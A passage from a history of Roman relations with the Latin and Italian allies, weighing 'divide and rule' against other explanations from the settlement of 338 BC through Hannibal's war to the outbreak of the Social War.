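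This chapter does not recommend divide and rule, an idea sometimes credited to Machiavelli. In *The Prince*, he criticises Florence's practice of holding Pistoia by encouraging its factions, because a divided city falls quickly when an enemy approaches. He comes closer to the modern description of Rome in *Discourses* 2.13, where he says that the Romans tricked the Latins by calling them partners while making them servants. In his account, the Romans used Latin soldiers to conquer the peoples around them until Rome was strong enough to beat anyone, and the Latins understood what had happened only after they saw Rome defeat the Samnites. But this is a theory about deception, and it concerns the years before the settlement.

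### Where does "divide and rule" come from?

No surviving ancient text is known to contain the Latin phrase *divide et impera*, though modern books attribute it to Philip II of Macedon, Julius Caesar and others, usually without a reference. It was in circulation by the early seventeenth century. The Italian satirist Traiano Boccalini, who died in 1613, quoted it as a common political principle in his commentary on the Roman historian Tacitus. In 1615 Francis Bacon wrote to King James I about the "cunning maxim" *separa et impera*, "separate and rule". James Madison called *divide et impera* the "reprobated axiom of tyranny" in a letter to Thomas Jefferson in 1787.

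The philosopher Immanuel Kant included "divide and rule" among three maxims of dishonest politicians in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He explained that a ruler could stir up quarrels between foreign states and then subdue them one after another, while pretending to help the weaker side. Devereaux describes Roman expansion in similar terms. Rome usually entered a region by allying with a weaker power there, then defended it against a stronger neighbour. In Devereaux's account, however, Rome used existing quarrels rather than starting them as Kant's politician does.

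Ancient writers knew the idea of divide and rule. Aristotle lists setting people against one another among the methods of tyrants. Tacitus comes closest to the situation of the Latins in a passage about the Britons in his *Agricola*, written around AD 98. He says that nothing helps Rome more against strong peoples than their failure to plan together. Two or three British states rarely meet to deal with a common danger, so they fight one at a time and all lose. But Tacitus does not claim that Rome caused the Britons' disunity.

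Historians who say that Rome "divided and ruled" the Latins are using a modern phrase. The Romans could still have had such a policy, but nobody can prove it by citing a Roman motto.

### A deliberate design?

The strongest version of the theory that Rome divided its neighbours by design predates modern scholarship. In his 1734 book on the greatness and decline of the Romans, the French philosopher Montesquieu portrayed the senate as following consistent maxims of conquest over centuries. He noted that it broke up the Achaean and Boeotian leagues in Greece and encouraged rival parties inside the cities it left free.

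The best evidence for a planned system is that Rome repeated the policy. It abolished the joint councils of most of the Latins in 338 BC and of the rebel Hernici after 306, and split Macedonia into regions in 167. After defeating the Achaeans in 146 BC, it dissolved the Greek leagues. Pausanias, a Greek travel writer of the second century AD, says that Rome also stopped wealthy Greeks from owning property abroad, a restriction similar to the Latins' loss of *commercium*. He adds that the Romans took pity on the Greeks a few years later and lifted these restrictions. Senators served for life and remembered past policy over generations, so they could have applied a lesson from Latium elsewhere.

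In Latium itself, the bans on marriages, property rights and councils between communities make it very likely that Rome intended some division of the Latins. Livy does not state a motive, but Rome gained no land, soldiers or money when a man from Norba lost the right to marry a woman from Setia, and it is hard to think of any purpose for the ban on councils except to prevent joint decisions. No senate decree stating this aim survives to settle the matter.

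The evidence for a plan to divide all of Italy is much weaker. In 304 BC Rome made treaties with whole peoples, including the Marsi, whose many towns it could have dealt with separately if it had wanted to divide them. When only some of the Marsi rebelled in 302 BC, Rome again made its agreement with the people as a whole. However, according to the Greek historian Diodorus, Rome took land from the Paeligni around 305 BC and gave citizenship to those who seemed well disposed. Morelli thinks these were the leaders of a pro-Roman faction. Such grants could split a people from within, though their immediate purpose may have been to repay friends, as with the horsemen of Capua.

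### Local decisions

Devereaux prefers to see the alliance system as the result of "localized, ad hoc decisions". Rome won a war, dealt with the people it had beaten, and then got into another war, usually with their neighbours. No one had to imagine the final arrangement in advance. He thinks the change from one alliance with a league to many separate alliances was probably gradual.

Helm (2017) reaches a similar conclusion about the fourth century BC in *A Troubled Beginning*, arguing that the evidence from the years after the Latin War does not suggest that the Romans immediately set out to build a system of alliances. They first had to organise the land they had taken, which was slow and sometimes difficult. The Second Samnite War, which began in 326 BC and went badly for Rome at times, pushed them to do more. If Helm is right, the settlement of 338 BC was an attempt to deal with Latium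 that only later looked like the beginning of something larger.

The settlement had many delays and loose ends, as one would expect if the Romans were improvising. The new citizens waited six years to vote, the colonists at Antium went some twenty years without proper laws, and Capua probably received its terms years after the Latins. Livy records the foundation of Carseoli twice, in 302 and 298 BC, perhaps because four years passed between the decision to found the colony and its completion. None of this rules out a plan, since governments often carry out plans badly. A better test is whether the terms followed a consistent rule. No rule that historians have proposed, such as distance from Rome, accounts for every case.

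The Romans also chose new consuls every year. A consul who had just taken a town's surrender had good reason to propose terms the senate had accepted before, especially if the earlier settlement had held. Such copying could produce a pattern that nobody had designed, which may be why the arrangements look systematic in a modern table.

### Bargains among leading families

In *The Early Roman Expansion into Italy*, Terrenato focuses on the landed elites of central and southern Italy rather than on the senate. He argues that Rome's expansion in the fourth and third centuries BC rested on a "grand bargain" among these elites, and that military conquest mattered much less than historians usually suppose. Aristocratic families in different cities had interests and connections that crossed political boundaries. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, he stresses their blood ties and their common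 fear of the Gauls and Carthaginians. On this account, the leading men of an Italian city might have accepted Roman leadership because it secured their own position and let them take part in politics beyond their own city.

Several facts fit the view that the real agreement was between families. Capua's horsemen gained from the settlement, while its commoners paid for it. Lucius Fulvius of Tusculum became consul at Rome within a generation of the war, and families from Lanuvium later followed him into the senate. An agreement between families would also help explain why the Paeligni had a pro-Roman party.

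But the Latin War is one of the harder cases for Terrenato's argument. Rome garrisoned the Latin cities, took land for its own settlers and exiled the entire senate of Velitrae. Its marriage ban also fell hardest on leading families. The ban could have made a bargain with Rome more attractive by leaving Roman families as the best marriage partners for ambitious Latins, but only if Latins kept the right to marry Romans, which Roselaar denies. Even then, the ban looks more like pressure than negotiation.

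More evidence about families could strengthen his case. If the same family names appear among a city's magistrates before and after it came under Rome, and later among Roman officeholders, the city's elite probably made terms that suited them. Archaeologists can also look for rich tombs and large farms that stayed in use. Burnt layers, abandoned farms and new field boundaries from the time of the conquest would weaken his case.

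### Was 338 BC a turning point?

Historians offering any of these explanations have to decide how much importance to give to the year 338 BC. Pelgrom (2019) questions the habit of treating it as the start of a new era in Roman colonisation in *Roman colonial historiography and the 338 BC turning point theory*, a chapter in a collection edited by Cifarelli and colleagues.

In the conventional account, Roman colonisation changed sharply after 338 BC. Before then, many colonies were joint ventures with the Latins or the work of warlords and their followers, who took over a town and often kept some of its inhabitants. Afterwards, the Roman state sent out organised groups of settlers, surveyed the land in regular plots and built the new towns at strategic sites. If this is right, the Romans appear to have adopted a coherent policy soon after they dissolved the League.

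*Settler Colonialism and Colonization in the Ancient World* notes that archaeologists have found puzzling gaps between the official foundation dates of colonies and the features that are supposed to identify them. Most of the written accounts also date from long after the foundations, so their authors may have projected the practices of their own time back onto the fourth century BC. A regular grid of fields laid out generations after a colony's foundation is not evidence of what the senate wanted when it founded the colony.

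The best test would be to compare well-dated colonies founded before and after 338 BC. If Setia, founded in 382 BC, and Cales, founded in 334, had similar layouts and similar mixtures of settlers and locals, the idea of a new colonial policy would lose much of its support. A sudden change in both would strengthen it.

This criticism does not cast doubt on the dissolution of the League, so 338 BC was a real political break for the Latins, even if the Romans went on founding colonies much as before.

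### Can a system divide people without a plan?

Rome's alliances could work as a system without having been planned as one. Rome defeated or befriended its neighbours at different times, so they got different terms, and those with better terms had more to lose. Because each community dealt with Rome, its magistrates knew the Roman senate better than they knew the councils of other communities. These effects would have followed even if every consul had thought only about ending his own war.

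Old rivalries also helped keep Rome's allies loyal. When Rome entered a region to protect a weak state from a strong one, it usually ended up allied with both and guaranteed each one's security against the other. Devereaux, drawing on the historian Michael Fronda, notes that this could make the system more resilient. If the strongest city in a region rebelled, its smaller neighbours had reason to fear it and stay close to Rome. Rome could benefit from these fears without creating them, as long as it could still offer protection.

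The senate still saw the value of keeping people apart and sometimes acted on it. Its decree of 186 BC against the worship of Bacchus forbade worshippers to keep a common fund or bind themselves to one another by oaths, and required special permission for any gathering of more than five people. The senators were evidently alarmed by a network that ran through many communities and whose members swore their own oaths. They knew which kinds of cooperation to forbid, although they were reacting to a particular scare.

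## Did the allies stay divided when Hannibal invaded?

In the Second Punic War (218–201 BC) Rome's Italian allies had a powerful outsider to fight beside, which the Latins had lacked in 338 BC. The Carthaginian general Hannibal crossed the Alps in 218 BC and set out to beat Rome by detaching its allies. The Gauls of the Po valley joined him, but further south the alliances held through two years of Roman defeats. In the summer of 216 BC, near the Apulian town of Cannae, Hannibal destroyed the largest army Rome had yet fielded. Fronda, in *Between Rome and Carthage*, estimates that at least 50,000 Romans and allies died there. Within days, communities in southern Italy began to change sides.

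Many allies deserted Rome after Hannibal invaded, but they left one at a time, and their neighbours often stayed. If only fear of Rome and the lack of a partner had kept them from combining before, they should have left in large groups.

### Who left and who stayed

| Area | Joined Hannibal | Stayed with Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Apulia | Arpi, Salapia, Herdonea | Canusium, Teanum |
| Campania | Capua and several smaller towns, including Atella | Naples, Nola, Cumae, Nuceria, Acerrae |
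| Samnium | Hirpini, Caudini | Pentri |
| Lucania | Most of the Lucanians | A minority |
| The toe of Italy | The Bruttii, Locri and Croton, in 216–215 BC | Rhegium; Petelia and Consentia until Hannibal's side besieged them |
| The gulf of Tarentum | Tarentum, Metapontum, Heraclea and Thurii, in 213–212 BC | The Roman garrison in the citadel of Tarentum |
| Etruria and Umbria | No recorded defection | All |

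Hannibal came closest to winning a whole area on the gulf of Tarentum, where every major city from Thurii to Tarentum defected to him. But they did so three or four years after Cannae, when Rome had begun to recover, and the garrison in the citadel of Tarentum never surrendered.

The evidence for what each city decided during Hannibal's invasion is better than the evidence for 338 BC, but it is still one-sided. Polybius's continuous account of the war breaks off after Cannae, so historians rely mostly on Livy for the debates inside the cities.

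### Capua and its neighbours

Fronda explains the pattern by rivalries between neighbouring cities. Because Rome had many more men than Hannibal, he needed many of its allies to revolt within a short time. But each city considered how his victory would affect its position among its neighbours, and a prospect that attracted one city often alarmed another nearby.

Capua was the most important city to join Hannibal. It was the second city of Italy and, according to Mommsen, could field 30,000 infantry. Its people had been Roman citizens without the vote for more than a century. Livy blames their revolt on luxury, an unruly populace, and Pacuvius Calavius, a nobleman popular with the commoners who had gained control of the city's senate. He also reports that the leading families hesitated because many had married into Roman families and 300 young noblemen were serving with the Roman forces in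 Sicily.

In Fronda's view, the prospect of more land and power finally persuaded Capua's senate. Livy has a Capuan envoy argue that the city could now rule Italy and recover the land Rome had unjustly taken from it, which must mean the Falernian plain. Hannibal agreed that no Carthaginian official would have authority over a Capuan, that no Capuan would have to serve in his army, and that the city would keep its own laws and magistrates. He also let the Capuans pick 300 Roman prisoners to exchange for the horsemen in Sicily.

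Nearby cities had no reason to welcome a more powerful Capua. In *Hannibal and the Italian Cities* (2002), an early summary of his argument, Fronda points out that Capua soon tried to seize Cumae without Hannibal's help, and that the people of Nola asked for a Roman garrison because they feared a Capuan attack. Naples turned down Hannibal's repeated offers. A century earlier, in the Second Samnite War, Naples and Nola had fought against Rome while Capua was on Rome's side. Now they stayed loyal to Rome while Capua defected, so they were again on the opposite side from Capua.

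### Arpi and its neighbours

Apulia, the region around Cannae, had a similar history. Arpi was its most powerful city and the first in Italy to join Hannibal. It had once dominated its part of the plain, and Fronda thinks it hoped to do so again with Carthaginian backing. Smaller towns that had traditionally followed Arpi joined Hannibal soon afterwards.

Canusium and Teanum had ambitions of their own, and Arpi, backed by Hannibal's army, threatened both. Canusium took in the surviving consul and his men after Cannae, despite the danger. It was still resisting in 209 BC, when Hannibal tried to persuade its people to revolt and an approaching Roman army forced him to leave. In the Second Samnite War, Arpi had sided with Rome and the other two cities had opposed it.

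The same reversal in two regions is strong evidence that these cities chose sides more to oppose each other than to support or oppose Rome. But the argument depends on a good deal of reconstruction. Lomas (2011), reviewing the book in *Michael P. Fronda*, finds it persuasive but says much of it must remain speculative. She also warns against explaining the rivalries by ethnic hostility, since southern Italians often made alliances across ethnic lines.

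Mommsen explained Arpi's choice more simply, by the harm it had suffered from the Roman colony at Luceria, a few miles away. Uzentum, in the heel of Italy, had suffered badly too, from the colony at Brundisium, and it also joined Hannibal. The two explanations are compatible, because a city that had lost land to Roman colonists had more reason to want its old position back. But the loss of land cannot explain why the smaller Apulian towns followed Arpi, or why Canusium didn't.

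### Why the rebels added so little to Hannibal's army

Because only some of the allies revolted, the rebels were exposed. When Capua changed sides, the Romans could attack it from Nola and Cumae. Rome's generals now avoided Hannibal and marched against whichever of his allies he was not protecting. Each rebel city therefore wanted to keep its men at home and Hannibal's army nearby, but he could not protect them all at once. Devereaux estimates that in 215 BC, at the peak of Carthage's war effort, the rebel Italians supplied only about 17,000 men in the field, almost all Bruttians and Lucanians. That was roughly a tenth of all the troops then fighting for Carthage, and little more than half of what Capua alone could have raised.

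Hannibal's promises deepened the division among the allies. Capua had joined him on condition that its people need not serve as soldiers. Livy says Locri received independence under its own laws in return for keeping the city open to the Carthaginians. Hannibal had to offer better terms than Rome, and since Rome mainly demanded soldiers from its allies, the obvious way was to ask for fewer. As far as the surviving accounts show, each rebel city had a separate agreement with Hannibal, as it had with Rome, but none with the other rebels, and they never set up a common council or joint command.

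Hannibal also found it hard to keep the allies he had won. In 210 BC, Livy reports, someone betrayed Salapia to the Romans, and the leading men of Herdonea held secret talks with Gnaeus Fulvius, a Roman commander camped outside the town. Hannibal reached Herdonea by forced marches and killed Fulvius and thousands of his men. He expected the town to desert him once he left, so he executed the men who had negotiated, moved the whole population to Metapontum and Thurii, and burnt the town, which probably did little to reassure his other allies.

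### Loyalty, numbers and garrisons

Before Fronda, historians mostly explained Hannibal's failure by Rome's greater resources or by the allies' loyalty. In the loyalty argument, Rome's terms had been good enough to make the allies want to stay. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2012), in *Michael P. Fronda, Between Rome and Carthage*, defends a version of this argument. He accepts Fronda's general result but thinks Fronda underrates a sense of community that had gradually developed among the allies. He also questions what Hannibal could offer them, since they already lived under their own laws and could not have had full freedom. Even a defeated Rome would have remained powerful, and the allies would have needed Carthage, a foreign state overseas, to protect them from it.

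Some of the evidence supports him. The victories of 218 and 217 BC won Hannibal no ally south of the Po valley, and Etruria and Umbria did not defect even after Cannae. Soldiers from Praeneste, Rome's old enemy, were on their way to join the Roman army in 216 BC when they heard about Cannae. Key to Umbria notes that they and a contingent from Perusia in Etruria made up most of the force that then held Casilinum, a river crossing near Capua. Livy says that the senate rewarded the Praenestines with double pay and five years' exemption from service. It also offered them Roman citizenship, but they declined, evidently because they were content to be loyal allies and saw no advantage in becoming Romans.

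A shared Italian feeling is harder to establish. Lomas points out that most ancient accounts date from after 90 BC, when everyone understood what "Italy" meant, and that it is uncertain how far people had such an idea in Hannibal's time. Loyalty did not follow the quality of the terms either. Capua's people had better private rights at Rome than most allies, but Capua still left the alliance. Good terms may have kept contented cities from trying to leave, but they do not explain why Capua and Nola chose differently.

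Hannibal's opponents could also replace their losses. Rome kept four to six legions in Campania in most years after Cannae, besides its armies elsewhere. Fronda himself writes in his chapter *Campania* (2010) that these legions and the garrisons in key cities largely explain why Hannibal failed to build on his success there. Von Ungern-Sternberg adds that Hannibal was bad at taking large cities by siege and never attacked the chain of Latin colonies across the south, at Luceria, Venusia, Beneventum and Brundisium. All this explains very well why Rome won once the war became one of attrition, but it explains less about the weeks after Cannae, when Nola and Canusium had to choose sides while Rome had no large army left in the south.

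Garrisons had mixed results. Roman troops crossed from Sicily to Rhegium in time to make the Carthaginians withdraw, and the garrison at Nola probably kept that city on Rome's side. But Tarentum rebelled even though it had a garrison and had given Rome hostages. According to Livy, the hostages from Tarentum and Thurii escaped from Rome in 212 BC, and the Romans caught them, flogged them and threw them from the Tarpeian rock, the usual place for executing traitors. The killings enraged both cities, and conspirators at Tarentum let Hannibal in. Devereaux contrasts Rome, which relied mainly on incentives, with Hannibal's family, which held many Spanish hostages at New Carthage. The contrast holds for most of Italy but not for these two Greek cities, where taking hostages did Rome more harm than good.

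The rivalries best explain who joined Hannibal first and who refused, while Rome's numbers explain why a partial revolt was not enough. The two reinforced each other. If Rome had been weaker, Hannibal could have managed with the allies he had, and if all Campania had followed Capua, the Romans would have had no friendly towns to hold there. In his concluding chapter, Fronda agrees with the historian Adrian Goldsworthy's suggestion that the rebels lacked a common identity or purpose, but thinks it more accurate to say that they had too many "mutually exclusive identities and agendas".

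### Had Rome created the rivalries?

The main rivalries were older than Roman rule. Capua was already at odds with Naples and Nola in the fourth century BC, before Rome controlled any of them, and the rivals in Apulia were already enemies when Rome first made alliances there. In von Ungern-Sternberg's summary of Fronda's finding, Roman supremacy had suspended local rivalries without removing them. Devereaux writes that the conquest had "frozen" them.

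Rome nevertheless kept these rivalries from being resolved. Without Rome, Capua might have absorbed Cumae and Nola within a century, or lost to them. Because Rome protected each city from the others, none settled its old quarrels by conquest or had to settle them by negotiation. When Hannibal made war between neighbours possible again, each city still had its old enemies. This is an inference, since no one can know what Campania would have looked like without Rome, but it fits what Capua did as soon as it was free to act.

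Rome did create some divisions inside cities by encouraging government by wealthy families, who then needed Roman support against their own people. Mommsen thought Capua the most remarkable example, because Rome gave its nobles privileged courts and separate places of assembly. The Samnite town of Compsa had two rival groups of nobles, one of which owed its influence to Roman favour. After Cannae the leader of the other group invited Hannibal in, and he took the town without a fight. Rome's support for one group had given the other a reason to rebel.

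Livy claims that in every Italian city the senate supported Rome and the common people supported Carthage. Fronda instead sees competition within the ruling class, with some nobles firmly on each side and most willing to join either. Von Ungern-Sternberg complains that Fronda deals with Livy's claim only here and there. Compsa fits Fronda's view better than Livy's, because both factions there were noble. The classes probably were hostile to each other at Capua, where the commoners had paid the horsemen an annual sum since the settlement. But the senate there also joined Hannibal, and if the hope of ruling Campania won it over, it did not act only because the people forced it to.

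### Did a community's status predict its choice?

The Capuans were the only large body of Roman citizens to join Hannibal. Their lack of a vote does not explain this on its own, since the people of Cumae and Acerrae had the same status and stayed with Rome. Both towns were small neighbours of Capua, and that seems to have mattered more to their choice than voting rights.

In every southern region, some allies with ordinary treaties defected to Hannibal and others stayed loyal to Rome. Livy records no defection by a town of full citizens, but most of these towns were close to Rome, where Hannibal never stayed for long. The Latin colonies provide the clearest evidence that status affected loyalty, because Livy records no defections among them either, even though some were in the middle of rebel territory.

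The colonists had several reasons to hold out. Many were descended from Romans, and they spoke Latin among people who mostly did not. Above all, they lived on land that Rome had taken from the people around them. If Hannibal had won, Arpi would presumably have wanted back the land it had lost to Luceria. The colonists depended on Rome to keep their farms, so no offer from Hannibal could have been worth much while he was also courting the former owners.

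When Capua fell in 211 BC, Rome punished it severely. By the next year a Roman commander was selling the property of its leading citizens and letting out its land for rents in grain. Rome also helped the loyal towns nearby. Nuceria was in ruins, and its people asked to settle at Atella, which had rebelled, so the senate moved the Atellans to Calatia to make room for them. Rewarding Nuceria's loyalty with Atella's houses is unlikely to have improved relations between the two towns. The people of Acerrae got permission to rebuild their own burnt houses.

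### The refusal of 209 BC

The Latins came closest to joint resistance in 209 BC, two years after Capua fell, over the treatment of their soldiers. The senate had already sent the survivors of Cannae to serve in Sicily as a punishment, and that year it sent 4,344 survivors of the defeat at Herdonea to join them. Most of the men were Latins or other allies, and Livy says that sending them away nearly caused a great rising.

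At meetings among the Latins and allies, people complained that levies and soldiers' pay had been draining them for ten years. They said a man was better off captured by the Carthaginians than enlisted by the Romans, because Hannibal sent his allied prisoners home without ransom while Rome sent its soldiers into exile. If the old soldiers never came back and Rome kept calling up new ones, soon nobody would be left. The allies should refuse men and money now, they argued, since they would soon have none to give. If the Romans saw that all the allies agreed, they would have to think about making peace.

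Livy composed this summary himself, but its reasoning is clear. The allies wanted to end the war by withholding the men Rome needed to fight it, which required them to be unanimous, or nearly so. They did not propose to join Hannibal.

Twelve of the thirty Latin colonies Rome had at the time told the consuls, through their delegates in Rome, that they had no men or money to give. The twelve were Ardea, Nepet, Sutrium, Alba, Carseoli, Sora, Suessa, Circeii, Setia, Cales, Narnia and Interamna. The consuls, Quintus Fabius Maximus and Quintus Fulvius Flaccus, called this a revolt and ordered the delegates to go home and consult their people again. They reminded the delegates that the colonists were Romans by descent, not Capuans or Tarentines, and that Rome had settled them on land taken from its enemies. The delegates replied that there was nothing to discuss at home, because no men were left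 to enlist. When the consuls told the senate, most senators thought that the other colonies and the allies would follow, and that all of them had agreed to betray Rome.

The remaining eighteen complied. They were Signia, Norba, Saticula, Fregellae, Luceria, Venusia, Brundisium, Hadria, Firmum, Ariminum, Pontiae, Paestum, Cosa, Beneventum, Aesernia, Spoletium, Placentia and Cremona. Their spokesman, Marcus Sextilius of Fregellae, said the colonies had the required soldiers ready and would supply more if Rome needed them.

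### Why the other colonies did not join

The consuls skilfully sounded out the eighteen before asking for a public answer, so they ran little risk of a second public refusal. They then had the senate thank the eighteen by decree and presented their delegates to the assembly of the people. The senate forbade anyone to mention the other twelve, and the consuls did not dismiss, detain or speak to their delegates. A harsher response might have pushed the twelve toward Hannibal, won them sympathy, or given the others something to rally against.

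The colonies also faced different levels of danger. The twelve that refused were all in central Italy, between southern Umbria and northern Campania, where Hannibal was no longer much of a threat by 209 BC. Among those that complied, Luceria, Venusia, Brundisium, Beneventum and Paestum were close to the fighting in the south, and Placentia and Cremona were outposts among hostile Gauls. A shortage of Roman soldiers would have been disastrous for them. Livy does not explain the division, and geography cannot explain all of it. Norba and Signia, in the hills south-east of Rome, were as safe as their neighbour Setia, which had refused, but they complied. They were the only two of the seven colonies from before 338 BC to do so.

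Each refusal also increased the burden on the colonies that obeyed. If twelve sent nobody, Rome had to find the men elsewhere, and Sextilius had just offered extra ones. This could have encouraged the other eighteen to refuse too, but only if they expected enough others to do the same. They had no league whose vote could commit them all, and they had recently seen Rome punish Capua. The twelve could not protect anyone who joined them, while the consuls could promise honour immediately and hint at punishment later.

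### The punishment of 204 BC

For about five years the twelve colonies sent no soldiers, and Rome did nothing about it. By 204 BC Rome had recovered nearly all the rebel cities and confined Hannibal to a corner of the south. Livy writes that when the senate met to discuss recruits for the legions overseas, some members said it no longer had to tolerate the refusal it had put up with during the crisis. They complained that the twelve had enjoyed their exemption as if it were a reward, while yearly levies wore out the good and obedient allies.

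The senate summoned the magistrates and ten leading citizens of each colony to Rome and set these terms:

- Each colony was to supply twice the largest number of infantry it had ever sent since Hannibal entered Italy.
- Each was to supply 120 horsemen as well, or three foot soldiers for every horseman it could not find.
- The colonies were to choose their richest men, and Rome would send them wherever it needed reinforcements outside Italy.
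- Each was to pay a yearly tax of one as for every thousand of assessed property.
- Each was to hold a census under the rules of the Roman censors and deliver the sworn results to Rome.

The terms fell hardest on the wealthy, who had presumably made the decision to refuse. The census mattered in the longer run, because the consuls could now check a colony's claim that it had no men left against its own sworn figures.

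The delegates protested that they could hardly find even the normal number. They begged to put their case to the senate, but the consuls refused to let them in until the soldiers arrived. The consuls kept the leading citizens in Rome and sent the magistrates home to raise the troops. The twelve colonies had acted together in 209 BC, but now each magistrate returned alone to a town whose leading men were held in Rome. All twelve produced their recruits. According to Livy, they did so without difficulty, because five years without a levy had left them with more young men.

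## How did the Italian allies unite in 91 BC, and how did Rome split them?

Late in 91 BC much of Italy went to war with Rome in what historians call the Social War, from *socii*, the Latin word for allies. Unlike Hannibal's Italian allies, the rebels had a common government, with a shared council and joint command, which they set up without help from most of the Latins.

The evidence is poorer than for Hannibal's war. Livy's books on the outbreak and the main campaigns survive only as short ancient summaries, *Periochae 71–75*. The fullest narrative is in the *Civil Wars* of Appian, a Greek historian who wrote more than two centuries later. Diodorus was alive during the war, but *Diodorus Siculus, Book 37* survives only in excerpts that later readers copied.

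### Grievances after Hannibal

Roman citizenship was worth much more in the second century BC than it had been in 338 BC. Rome stopped collecting the property tax from its citizens in 167 BC, while the allies still had to pay their own troops. Citizens, unlike allies, could also appeal against a magistrate who wanted to flog or execute them. In a speech of the 120s BC, the reformer Gaius Gracchus told of a young Roman envoy near Venusia, a Latin colony, who had a herdsman beaten to death with the straps of his litter because the man had jokingly asked whether the bearers were carrying a corpse. Diodorus tells of a Latin comedian, Saunio, who calmed a murderous crowd of Picentes by reminding them that he was not a Roman and had to fear the magistrates' rods just as they did.

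Land also caused trouble. Many allies farmed Roman public land, some without permission, and they stood to lose it after 133 BC, when Gaius's brother Tiberius carried a law to reclaim large holdings for poor citizens. Some Romans suggested giving the allies citizenship if they stopped opposing the scheme, and the Italians reportedly preferred citizenship to the land. Marcus Fulvius Flaccus, consul in 125 BC and a member of the land board, took up the idea, but the senate did not want its subjects as political equals, and the proposal failed.

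Fregellae, the Latin colony that had promised Rome extra soldiers in 209 BC, rebelled the same year. A Roman praetor forced it to surrender and destroyed it. Some historians attribute the revolt to its mixed population, since thousands of Samnite and Paelignian families had moved there. In *State formation and the Social War*, Guy Bradley doubts this, because other colonies, such as Narnia, had similar immigration and did not rebel. He thinks Fregellae must have expected more support from other Latin cities than it received. No source records whether the Fregellans had asked for help beforehand or only hoped for it.

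Moving to Rome also became harder. The senate restricted Latin migration in 177 BC, and in 95 BC the Licinian-Mucian law targeted Italians passing as citizens. Bradley sees the expulsions as one sign that many allies wanted citizenship well before the war.

### What the allies gained from the Roman army

According to Livy, Rome banned common councils in 338 BC, which left most of the Latins with no political meeting of their own. By the second century BC, however, Rome was bringing men from all over Italy together every year to fight its wars.

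Jeremiah McCall describes the routine in a chapter of Armstrong and Fronda's *Romans at War*, relying mainly on Polybius. A consul's army usually had two legions and two "wings" of allies. One wing marched ahead of the legions and the other behind, and the units took turns at the front, where the water was cleanest. Every camp followed much the same plan, so the men knew where to pitch their tents. The allied infantry probably fought in a similar formation to the Romans.

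A Marsian officer could therefore spend months in the same camp as officers from Samnium and Lucania. He learned how they fought, whom he could trust, and enough Latin to talk to them. Bradley mentions that the allies had recently served together against the Cimbri and Teutones, northern peoples who threatened Italy at the end of the second century BC. Rome's demands had also made each community better at raising troops. Many allied towns had their own censors, who kept lists of men and property to meet Rome's levy, and the towns could use the same lists to raise an army against Rome.

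The best surviving description of these contacts concerns friendships between allies and Romans. In Diodorus, when a Roman army under Gaius Marius met the Marsi, men on both sides recognised former hosts, comrades and relatives by marriage. They put down their weapons and embraced, and the two generals talked about peace and citizenship. No source describes how Marsians and Samnites became friends in camp, but the way the army worked and the speed with which the rebels organised themselves strongly suggest that they did. Friendships with Romans probably also delayed the revolt, because they gave the allies' leaders reason to hope that someone in Rome would get them what they wanted.

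Rome may have left more of the older ties in place than "divide and rule" suggests. According to Bradley, Stéphane Bourdin argues that leagues of peoples such as the Umbrians survived the conquest and that Rome used them to raise troops. Bradley is not convinced. He accepts that peoples kept meeting at shared sanctuaries, but thinks many cities had their own treaties and raised their own men.

### From a broken promise to a common government

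In 91 BC the tribune Marcus Livius Drusus promised the allies citizenship. The summaries of Livy's history say he used their help to force through laws on land, grain and the courts, then could not keep his promise. Quintus Poppaedius Silo, a Marsian leader, stayed at Drusus's house in Rome while the allies were seeking citizenship. Diodorus preserves an oath, possibly forged by Drusus's enemies, in which an Italian swears to treat Drusus's friends and enemies as his own, to regard Drusus as his greatest benefactor if he becomes a citizen, and to pass the oath on to as many others as he can.

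The allies wanted different things from Drusus. Appian says Drusus's plan for new colonies worried the Italians, who thought they would lose the public land they farmed. Etruscans and Umbrians came to Rome and denounced the law. Then someone stabbed Drusus in his house. His opponents carried a law to prosecute anyone who had helped the Italians seek citizenship, and several leading senators went into exile. The allies had lost their patron, and Romans who might have replaced him now faced trial.

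Appian places the decision to revolt at this point. The Italians sent secret envoys to one another, formed a league and exchanged hostages. A town that had handed over the sons of its leading families could not easily back out, even if Rome made it a good offer. Roman agents were watching the towns, and one saw a young man being taken as a hostage from Asculum, in Picenum, to another town. A Roman commander named Servilius hurried to Asculum and threatened the people, who were celebrating a festival. Thinking he had discovered the plot, they killed him, his deputy and every other Roman in the town.

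The rebels chose Corfinium, in the country of the Paeligni, as their capital and renamed it Italia. According to Diodorus, they gave it a large forum, a council house, a treasury and plenty of supplies. A senate of 500 had full power over the war, and two consuls and twelve generals served under it. The consul Silo took the north and west with six of the generals, and his colleague, the Samnite Gaius Papius Mutilus, took the south and east with the other six. Appian says the rebels had about 100,000 men in their common forces, besides the troops that each town kept for its own defence. By contrast, rebel cities in Hannibal's war had mostly kept their men at home.

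Diodorus remarks that all this followed the Roman model, and some historians doubt that it was as neat as he describes. The coins are firmer evidence. The rebels struck silver denarii with the name *Italia* in Latin or *Viteliú* in Oscan, the language of the Samnites and many of their neighbours. One design shows men swearing an oath over a pig, and the American Numismatic Society's *The First ITALIA on Coinage* identifies the figure at its centre as a fetial, like Rome's own treaty priests. In the ritual, the priest cursed anyone who broke the oath to die as the pig did. The rebels thus bound the allies to one another with the same rite Rome had used to bind each ally to itself.

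### Who joined and who stayed out

Appian has the fullest list of rebels, though he is wrong to say that all of them had been hostile to Rome before.

| Area | In Hannibal's war | In the Social War |
|---|---|---|
| Marsi, Paeligni, Vestini and Marrucini | No recorded defection | Joined at the start |
| Picentes | Loyal | Asculum began the fighting |
| Samnites | Hirpini and Caudini defected; Pentri stayed | Most joined, including the Pentri |
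| Lucanians | Most defected | Joined |
| Apulia | Split | Split; the rebels forced some cities to join |
| Campania | Capua defected; Nola and Naples stayed | Pompeii joined; Capua stayed; the rebels captured Nola |
| Greek cities of the south | Several defected | Stayed out |
| Latin colonies | No defections | Venusia joined; the others stayed |
| Etruria and Umbria | No recorded defection | Some towns rebelled late in 90 BC |

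The Latins had the closest ties to Rome of any allies, and nearly all of them stayed with it. Livy's summaries mention troops they sent to help. The rebels soon besieged two Latin colonies in the mountains, Alba and Aesernia, and others gave Roman forces a place to retreat to. The colonists still lived on land Rome had taken from the rebels' ancestors. Only Venusia joined the rebels, perhaps because it was deep in their territory and far from any Roman army.

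Even so, the senate did not take the Latins' loyalty for granted. Bradley notes that early in the war it told one of the consuls to restore the temple of Juno Sospita, the goddess Rome had shared with Lanuvium since 338 BC. Mice had gnawed the shields at Lanuvium, which the soothsayers thought a terrible omen. Bradley takes the senate's order as evidence of real anxiety about the Latins, and thinks they may not have supported Rome enthusiastically until it offered them citizenship.

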